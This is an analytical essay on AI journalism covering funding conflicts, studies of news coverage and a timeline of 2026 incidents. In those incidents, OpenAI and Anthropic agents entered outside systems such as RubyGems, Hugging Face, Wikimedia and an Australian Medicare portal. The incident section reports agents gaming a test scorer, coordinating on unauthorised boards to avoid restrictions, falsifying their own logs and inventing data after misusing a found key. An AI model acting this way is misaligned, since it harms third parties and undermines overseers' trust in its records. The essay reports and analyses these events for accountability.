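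Other publishers have sued, including The New York Times, which filed a copyright infringement suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, which sued OpenAI. They want compensation for the articles the companies used to train their models, and they compete with a product that may answer readers' questions without sending them to a news site. They also stand to benefit if the public sees AI companies as careless or dishonest, because people who do are more likely to support tighter copyright rules. Readers who discount favorable coverage from publishers with licensing deals have reason to apply some of the same caution when a publisher that is suing AI companies criticizes them.

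The copyright suits can also force AI companies to hand over evidence, which licensing deals cannot. In the cases against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company to produce testimony that Sam Altman and others had given in Elon Musk's lawsuit. When a publisher settles in exchange for licensing income, the public may lose this source of evidence.

### Owners, sponsors and think tanks

Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and is the largest shareholder in Amazon, one of the world's biggest operators of data centres. The Post has published unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building more data centres, often without clearly mentioning his interest, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026). This is in one respect a more serious failure than NBC's, because the Post repeatedly published arguments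 for something in which its owner had a direct interest. However, these were opinion pieces. The Post's news reporters published the 2024 story about pressure on OpenAI's staff to rush safety tests, and nothing in the Pulitzer Center's account suggests that Bezos changed their work.

Advertising can create a similar problem. TheWrap's *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* reports that the only sponsor of the first season of Semafor's AI programme is Google's office software, which is sold together with Google's Gemini AI. Semafor is therefore judging the Tarbell Center's money while taking money from a frontier AI company. Viewers can at least see the sponsor's name.

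Technology companies also give to think tanks, and the best-known dispute over such gifts came before the current AI boom. In 2017 the New York Times reported that the think tank New America had parted with a team that studied monopolies, two months after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with Lynn's statement. She denied that Google had influenced her decision and said that Lynn had not worked openly with his colleagues. Outsiders could not tell how the donations, the complaint and the departure were connected.

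Think tanks that analyse AI policy face the same pressure to please their funders, whether those are companies or foundations. A foundation that fears AI could cause human extinction can lose interest in a researcher who finds the danger exaggerated, and a company can stop funding one who finds it real. Long grants from several donors would limit the damage in either case. The Tarbell Center is in a weak position because it would struggle to replace its funding from Coefficient Giving.

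### What readers are told

Nonprofit newsrooms and their funders have fairly similar disclosure rules. The Tarbell Center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, publishes the names of everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, will name donors at the same level on request unless they have asked to stay anonymous, according to its *Fundraising Guidelines*. Under the American Press Institute's published principles, newsrooms should not let funders review articles before publication or direct their conclusions.

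These rules help someone investigating a newsroom, but a reader of one article is unlikely to look up a donor list on another website. In the NBC case, that reader would have had to look up the reporter, discover the fellowship, and then find the Future of Life Institute among the centre's donors.

Axios did better in its article on OpenAI's renewed grant to the American Journalism Project. It disclosed in a note at the end that OpenAI can use part of Axios' archive, helps fund Axios' local expansion and supplies it with AI tools. The note left out the amount, so readers can't tell whether Axios could easily do without the money or would have to lay people off.

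A useful disclosure would appear in the article itself whenever a funder, or another group it supports, plays a part in the story. It would name the original donor as well as the intermediary, and give at least a rough size for the payment. If the publisher is involved in a lawsuit, the disclosure would mention that too. One sentence about Bezos and Amazon would have been enough for the Post's editorials on data centres.

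### From conflict of interest to bias

Someone has a conflict of interest when money or loyalty gives them a reason to depart from honest judgement, and they are biased when their work actually does so. The arrangements described here establish many conflicts of interest but provide much less evidence of bias.

The most detailed attempt to find bias in the fellows' work is the Washington Examiner's review of articles by the Tarbell Center's 2025 cohort. The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, and that many stories covered dangers such as deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and models that mislead their users. It did not compare these articles with those of AI reporters without a fellowship, who also write about deepfakes. The Examiner itself noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any newsroom a reason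 to prefer them. Most of the subjects it listed are also present harms, while the danger it said worried the donors was extinction.

Research on other industries suggests that money can change the news. Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen reported in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021) that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Recalls are a good test because every newspaper could learn of the same fault at the same time, so differences in coverage are easier to attribute to the newspapers themselves. Carmakers and AI companies differ in many ways, so the result can't be assumed to apply to AI coverage, but it is a reason to check whether money affects that coverage too.

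A researcher could apply the same logic to licensing deals. She would measure the share of each publisher's OpenAI stories that were critical before and after its deal, then compare the change with that at publishers without a deal. She needs this comparison because news events can change coverage at every publisher. Suppose the critical share rose from 40 to 45 percent at publishers with a deal and from 40 to 60 percent at those without one. The publishers with a deal would then be 15 points less critical than the general trend would predict. She would also need to check that the two groups had moved in parallel before the deals, since publishers friendly to AI may be more willing to sign. Stories about Google and Anthropic could serve as a second check, because a deal with OpenAI should affect them less.

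Studying the Tarbell fellows requires a different comparison. Editors may give fellows stories about risk because they have training in it, so a fair test would compare articles by fellows and by colleagues at the same newsroom on the same event. Raters should not know who wrote each article. They would record which dangers appear, whether the company's reply is presented fairly, whether the experts quoted receive money from the same donors as the fellowship, and how many errors later need correction. The researcher could also follow finalists who narrowly missed a place and went to work elsewhere, to separate the effect of the fellowship from the centre's choice of people.

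Both designs can measure only what newsrooms publish. To look for stories that editors avoided, a researcher would need to start with events every outlet knew about, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and record which outlets covered them late, briefly or not at all.

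## Who found the AI incidents of 2026, and how fast

During 2026, AI agents from several companies entered or misused other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. The incidents make a good test of outside monitoring because somebody had to notice each one, trace it to an AI company and tell the public, and the dates of most of these steps are known.

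### Cases and delays

In the table, the public "knew" about an incident once people could learn which company's agents were responsible. This matters most for RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. Its staff announced an attack within a day, but nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI for four months. Delays are measured from the start of the event. If the accounts give only a month, the delay is a range. A dash means the accounts don't include that information.

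| Case | Event | Who noticed first | Company knew | Public knew | Who made it public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | – | – | 30 July (91–120 days for the earliest) | Anthropic | A fourth disclosure in September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | From 11 May | RubyGems, 12 May | – | 11 September (123 days) | Researchers | OpenAI confirmed its agents' role |
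| German wiki (OpenAI) | May and June | A site moderator, June | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September (96–126 days) | Reuters, with researchers | OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
| Wikimedia (OpenAI) | May | Wikimedia | – | 5 October (127–157 days) | Wikimedia | Joint analysis with OpenAI |
| Exposed key (OpenAI) | By 25 May | OpenAI | 25 May | 16 September (at least 114 days) | OpenAI | New disclosure rules at OpenAI |
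| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 24 September (98 days) | Australian government | Taskforce and forensic investigation |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 22 July (11 days) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | METR investigation, Senate inquiry, California lawsuit |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | – | – | By 25 September | OpenAI | Pause in training |

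The median delay is at least 98 days for the seven cases with a delay figure. Manifold Security, an AI security company, listed 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found a shorter median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 12 percent of those disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24 percent fully explained the cause.

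### Noticing an attack and tracing it

The victims often noticed quickly that something was wrong. Finding out who had done it took much longer.

On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced that the site was facing a major malicious attack. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and blocked new sign-ups until 16 May, according to *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. RubyGems found no evidence that attempts to steal users' access keys had succeeded. Security companies treated the attack as an odd but otherwise ordinary malware campaign.

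Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their publicly visible names or author fields, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, published a report that used those names as evidence of the incident's origin. The report also showed that the agents had fetched 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents on a German website. RubyGems had said that its own data couldn't prove AI agents were involved, but after the report OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information for harmless tasks.

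Nightingale understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about the attack. The programmer Simon Willison saw two possible explanations and disliked both (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Either OpenAI still could not recognise the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face case, or it had recognised the attack and decided not to disclose it.

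The German website was DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there and turned parts of it into a forum for exchanging advice on tasks and on avoiding restrictions. A moderator began deleting pages in June. Nobody recognised the activity as the work of AI agents until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Two researchers, Nightingale's chief executive Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, then found it while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. They told Reuters that about half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' summary of the Reuters findings, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

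Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI executives had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The researchers could not have learned this from the wiki. Four people familiar with the matter said that colleagues, including lawyers, had resisted a wider investigation, according to *OpenAI a ascuns un atac în roi comis de agenți AI*, from the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

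On 5 September, a day after the story, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and said it needed to expand its disclosure practices. It did not immediately explain why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, searched its own records after these disclosures. On 5 October it announced that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits, almost all of them tests on pages that general readers don't see. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the foundation's data services in May. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reported that the foundation found no evidence of compromised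 systems or data. The foundation complained about the effort it took to work out whose agents they were. OpenAI thanked it for its "detailed findings", according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026), so a nonprofit was informing an AI company about the company's own agents.

The attack on Hugging Face was found faster than the other incidents. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The New York Times reported in Martin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, that OpenAI did not know about the hack until Hugging Face told it "weeks later", but the published dates put OpenAI's discovery nine days after the attack began. OpenAI has said that agents also compromised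 some of its own infrastructure during that period, between 13 and 19 July.

### Ninety-eight days in Australia

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence. On 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them by date.

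OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June, US time, the agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to review billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 55 days after the breach. OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

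OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42am on 10 September, 84 days after the access (83 if both dates are in Australian time). It went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

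Officials also tried to control when the public would find out. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff read that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and asked whether this one would be next. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York, when it was already 24 September in Australia. The government was therefore responsible for the last 14 of the 98 days. It had a good reason to secure the portal before telling the public, but it had done so nine days before the announcement.

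Albanese called the delay in notification unacceptable and ordered investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The failure to detect the breach is at least as serious as the delay, because Australia might never have known about it if OpenAI had not searched its own records.

### What companies disclosed themselves

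Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack little more than a week before the announcement, which may have encouraged Anthropic to search for similar cases or to publish those it knew of. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September.

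OpenAI published six cases on 16 September to show what a new disclosure policy would produce. Most concerned behaviour such as hiding errors from users or uploading files without permission. In the case shown in the table, a model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county found an access key online and used it without authorisation. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, 114 days before publishing the case. It discovered two others on 9 July and 9 August, 69 and 38 days before publication.

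Under the new policy, OpenAI intends to report some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them. News coverage gave deadlines of six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. But OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide which staff reports need further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The first six cases it disclosed did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Australia six days earlier. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press.

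Less is public about the timing of other companies' cases. The Indian Express noted that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. Google confirmed a case involving its Gemini models only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that looks for dangerous AI behaviour, published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.

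### Counting who told the public

Counting each announcement once, and Anthropic's first three breaches together, gives 13.

| First to tell the public | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 6 | Anthropic (two announcements), OpenAI's exposed key, US government sites, Meta, Moonshot AI |
| Victims | 2 | Hugging Face, Wikimedia |
| Governments | 2 | Medicare portal, UK institute's tests |
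| Reporters | 2 | German wiki, Google's Gemini |
| Researchers | 1 | RubyGems |

Some of these choices are debatable. Reuters and the researchers could share credit for the German wiki, because the researchers found it and gave Reuters their report. The British institute was disclosing a problem in its own tests, so in this case it is more like a company than like the Australian government.

Companies come first in this count, but outsiders were the first to notice four of the six incidents for which the first table names a first observer. All six involved OpenAI's agents. OpenAI noticed the other two, the exposed key and the Medicare breach. It should have had a large advantage in all six, because only it had the agents' own records.

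Neither count can include undiscovered incidents, which are unlikely to resemble the known ones. An agent that edits a public wiki leaves evidence that any researcher can read. When an agent enters a private company's database, only that company or the agent's operator is likely to find out, and both may prefer not to disclose it. The counts therefore probably overstate the share of incidents that researchers and reporters can catch.

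The known incidents also reflect where people looked. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its past runs, which exposed the Medicare breach. Studying the wiki then helped Nightingale recognise the RubyGems packages. Wikimedia concentrated its search on agents operated by OpenAI. A company whose agents nobody has searched for will have a cleaner record, so the large number of OpenAI cases does not prove that its agents misbehave more often than its competitors' agents.

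The delays have a similar bias. Suppose an agent entered a hospital's system in August 2026 and nobody found out until March 2027. It would have one of the longest delays of the year, but it would be missing from any table compiled in December 2026. Recent incidents appear only if someone caught them quickly, which makes disclosure seem to be speeding up even if nothing has improved.

Some evidence indicates how much is missing. Reuters reported that between May and July, OpenAI's agents used more than ten outside sites to communicate without permission, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Wikimedia заявила о проникновении ИИ-агентов OpenAI в свои проекты* (2026). METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also did not publish most of the cases in which it lost control during tests, according to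 California's lawsuit. Many of those cases may never have reached an outside system, so they can't simply be added to the 13.

New cases may start as the RubyGems case did, with a victim and no known operator. In December 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get credentials for the company's cloud computing account, and related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Criminals can also run agents, so the attacks would belong in the count only if someone traced them to an AI company's own training or tests.

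### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR had been asking AI companies to let independent researchers investigate serious incidents and the "motives" behind them. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. METR would have to reconstruct a past event, unlike in its tests of unreleased models.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

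The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last one. The agreement left out three questions that METR had earlier wanted such investigations to answer: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had led to the behaviour. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were.

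On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied many more. METR eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. It estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board during the week of the attack. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

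These records changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. Guarding the answers better can stop agents from stealing them, but it would not stop agents that are trying to corrupt the scoring.

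METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The entries METR found were all obvious experiments, and it saw no successful large-scale tampering, though it could not rule this out. Investigators of future incidents will depend on the same kind of records.

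METR described weaknesses in the investigation. Nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the team delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

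OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. METR admitted it worried that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

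The narrow scope left outsiders to find the wider pattern. In a footnote, METR mentioned that several researchers had described the models' general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days later, Reuters published the story of the German wiki. OpenAI maintained that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it, which was consistent with the agreed questions.

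### Official inquiries

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. He opened it about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is conducting a broader inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, though the incidents have given the commission more to examine.

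Australia responded most directly. A government taskforce is reviewing how agencies handle security incidents involving AI and whether the Medicare breach was a crime. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. Albanese said that agents might also have interacted with three other health and crime-statistics sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called those contacts "entirely normal" and the effect of the Medicare breach relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

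Vedomosti reported that Australia's parliament summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on 27 September because AI agents had accessed government sites without authorisation. The breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. The minister responsible for Services Australia has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

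## What studies of news coverage measure

Content analysis can test whether the press repeats AI companies' promises or spreads panic, as critics complain. Dozens of such studies exist, and a 2023 review by Brause and colleagues already covered 30 of them. The studies' results often seem to conflict because the researchers chose different newspapers, years or categories.

### Which articles get in

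Most studies start with a keyword search, which also returns many articles that are not mainly about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The search returned 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, including false matches such as stories about Air India. A language model then named the three central topics of each article, and the researchers kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of the three, less than a fifth of the total.

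In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) used Media Cloud, an open-source tool for searching the news, to check more than 1,600 English-language outlets. About 10 percent of stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2 percent for climate change. The 10 percent includes stories that mention AI once in passing. If the same fraction of them were mainly about AI as in Piper and Pearman's search, stories mainly about AI would make up less than 2 percent of all stories. This is a rough illustration, because the outlets and years differ.

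The mix of outlets can decide the result. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI that three American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Overall, more articles stressed AI's benefits than its costs:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
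| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

The Journal supplied nearly half the articles and was by far the most positive. Weighting the three newspapers equally would shrink benefits' lead over costs from nine percentage points to about two. Without the Journal, costs would lead by 46 percent to 34 percent. The published figure correctly describes the three newspapers' combined coverage, but someone who read only the Post would have seen a quite different balance.

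Paywalls also affect which outlets get counted. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, deliberately left out subscription sites. They used 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, because they thought most people get their news from such sites. Earlier research had relied heavily on The New York Times.

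For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sought a worldwide sample, starting with 1.2 million links to online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only links to national news outlets (235,636), then only those to outlets with a usable political bias rating (163,314). Their software could download only 42,853 of those articles, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. A language model then identified 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI. The final sample covers 27 countries, but all the articles are in English and few come from newspapers that charge readers.

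### How people and software sort them

Coding articles by hand is the oldest method. For the study of three newspapers, three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, such as whom it quoted and which benefits or drawbacks it mentioned. Vicsek and colleagues had the students code some of the same articles and calculated Krippendorff's alpha to check that they applied the rules in the same way. This statistic is 1 if coders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The scores were generally above 0.80, which researchers regard as good. But the method is slow, so few teams could code 16,000 articles this way.

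A dictionary method scores an article by counting words from a fixed list. The word "threat", for example, might add to the article's negative score. The method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it would also count "threat" as negative in a sentence about AI protecting a hospital from one. A topic model groups articles that use similar words. It can separate articles on health care from articles on regulation, but it doesn't show whether the writers approve of what they describe.

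Ryazanov and colleagues tried to capture more of the meaning with software that labels the situation a sentence describes and the role of each person or thing in it. If a sentence says that artists warn against AI-generated images, the software labels the situation as a warning, the artists as the speakers and the images as the topic. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are much narrower than the framing of a news story. The software examined only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT, so it missed those that referred to the system only as "it".

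Newer studies give whole articles to a large language model and ask it questions. Researchers check the answers against a sample that people have labelled, often using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored only 0.60 at sorting harms into types. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six types for which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases that people found. This reduced missed cases but not false alarms. For some types, human coders rejected more than a third of the cases the model had assigned.

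The researchers reviewed the errors and judged many of the model's choices plausible, since a story about a faked voice used to steal money, for example, could reasonably go under privacy, fraud or deception. They considered about 15 percent of the labels plainly wrong. The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used only seven broad categories and reached an F1 score of 0.90. Broad categories are easier to apply, but they can lump together very different stories.

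### Tone before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, the three American newspapers mostly treated AI as an everyday technology. Over half of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned its technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Grand promises were rare. Writers more often complained that AI had failed to live up to earlier promises, as in a Times article about IBM's Watson.

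Tone varied strongly with who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product discussed, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. This fits the complaint that reporters repeat what developers tell them, but the quotations may not have caused the tone. A reporter covering a successful new product will naturally call its makers, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call somebody else. Some reporters also supplied their own criticism, since 21 percent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed drawbacks.

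ChatGPT's release in November 2022 quickly changed the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles from the six months before the release and the six months after. The share containing at least one semantic frame connected with danger, such as weapons, crime or deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. In sentences about AI, warnings became about three times as common relative to everything else.

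Danger language can also describe AI helping, for example by detecting a disease. Two people read 400 danger sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger or a protection against it. One found that AI was the source in 35 percent of sentences before ChatGPT and 64 percent after. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Part of the rise came from specific uses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled.

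The second set of percentages covers only sentences the software had already selected for danger language, so it does not mean that two-thirds of AI news was alarming. After ChatGPT's release, 55 percent of the articles contained no danger language about AI. The researchers warned that Google, which they used to find the articles, may favour recent results. That could exaggerate the growth in coverage, but it is less likely to explain a change in the sentences' content.

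### Which dangers get covered

In the 27-country sample, reporters wrote far more about present harms than about extinction. Half the articles mentioned what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks, mainly economic damage and the use of AI to deceive people. A third mentioned legal problems and violations of rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of articles and environmental risks in 1.9 percent. An article could count in more than one category.

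These are percentages of the articles that described a negative effect of AI. The 7.2 percent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of the 42,853 that the team managed to download. Someone could quote the higher figure to argue that the press is obsessed with extinction, or the lower one to argue that it ignores the subject.

Categories cause similar problems. Allaham and colleagues' second study, which covered six countries, used a list of risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its seven main categories do not include extinction. Stories about humanity losing control of AI went under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with stories about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. In the United States, 20 percent of articles mentioned something in this category, but that figure does not measure how many discussed human extinction.

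The same study compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the 7,893 American articles in the study, only about 460 came from right-leaning outlets.

| Risk mentioned | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
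| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did. Their stories included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Both sets of stories count as discrimination, although the victims differ and the two sides would presumably want different remedies.

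In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks moderately more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of the articles on negative effects compared with 6.8 percent. Outlets rated least biased tended to mention almost every kind of risk less often than outlets at either end of the political spectrum.

### Are North American newspapers harder on AI?

Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence and summarize it in up to three keywords. An article counted as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13 that included risk, safety, privacy and responsibility. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from the other regions.

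North American reporters might be unusually worried about AI, or they might write negatively about most subjects. To find out which, the researchers took 4,000 articles that their topic filter had rejected as not being about AI, 1,000 from each region, and had the models label these and the AI articles as positive, neutral or negative. In North America, 33.1 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others. In the other regions, 12.8 to 14.7 percent of the AI articles and 14.9 to 24.5 percent of the others were negative. North American newspapers were therefore more negative in both groups, and AI articles were negative less often than the others in every region.

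The researchers then asked how much of the gap in cautionary lessons would remain if they compared only articles with the same sentiment. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 percent of negative articles and 30 percent of all others are cautionary in every region. Region A prints 40 negative articles out of 100, so 32 of those and 18 of the other 60 are cautionary, for a total of 50. Region B prints 10 negative articles out of 100, so 8 of those and 27 of the other 90 are cautionary, for a total of 35. The regions differ by 15 percentage points overall, but the gap disappears when negative articles are compared only with negative ones.

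In the real data, this adjustment reduced the gap from 15.1 to 5.0 points. The smaller gap remained when the researchers left out each newspaper in turn. The remaining gap came from the comparison with China and India, since Middle Eastern newspapers no longer differed measurably from North American ones. The researchers concluded that the caution largely reflects a broader North American habit of negative reporting.

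That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The comparison articles all came from the search for "AI", so they are not a sample of the news in general. A story about a murder or a football match could be among them only if it contained that term.

The wording of the sentiment question is a bigger problem. According to the published prompts, the models had to judge how each story represented AI, even in the comparison articles. If the models followed the prompts, the results measure attitudes to AI, not the newspaper's general gloominess. An article that portrays AI badly will also tend to have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for the portrayal would then remove much of the concern the researchers were trying to explain, and the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points would mainly show that two measures of the same attitude overlap. A better test would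 have the models rate the overall tone of randomly chosen articles, using a prompt that doesn't mention AI.

GPT-4o's odds of finding a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, a difference similar to the one between Chinese and North American newspapers before the adjustment. The choice of model did not create the regional gap, because both models processed every article and the gap appeared with each of them. But it makes any estimate of the percentage of cautionary articles hard to rely on. The keyword list is also broad enough to include "trust", so an article praising a hospital for winning patients' trust in its AI could count as cautionary.

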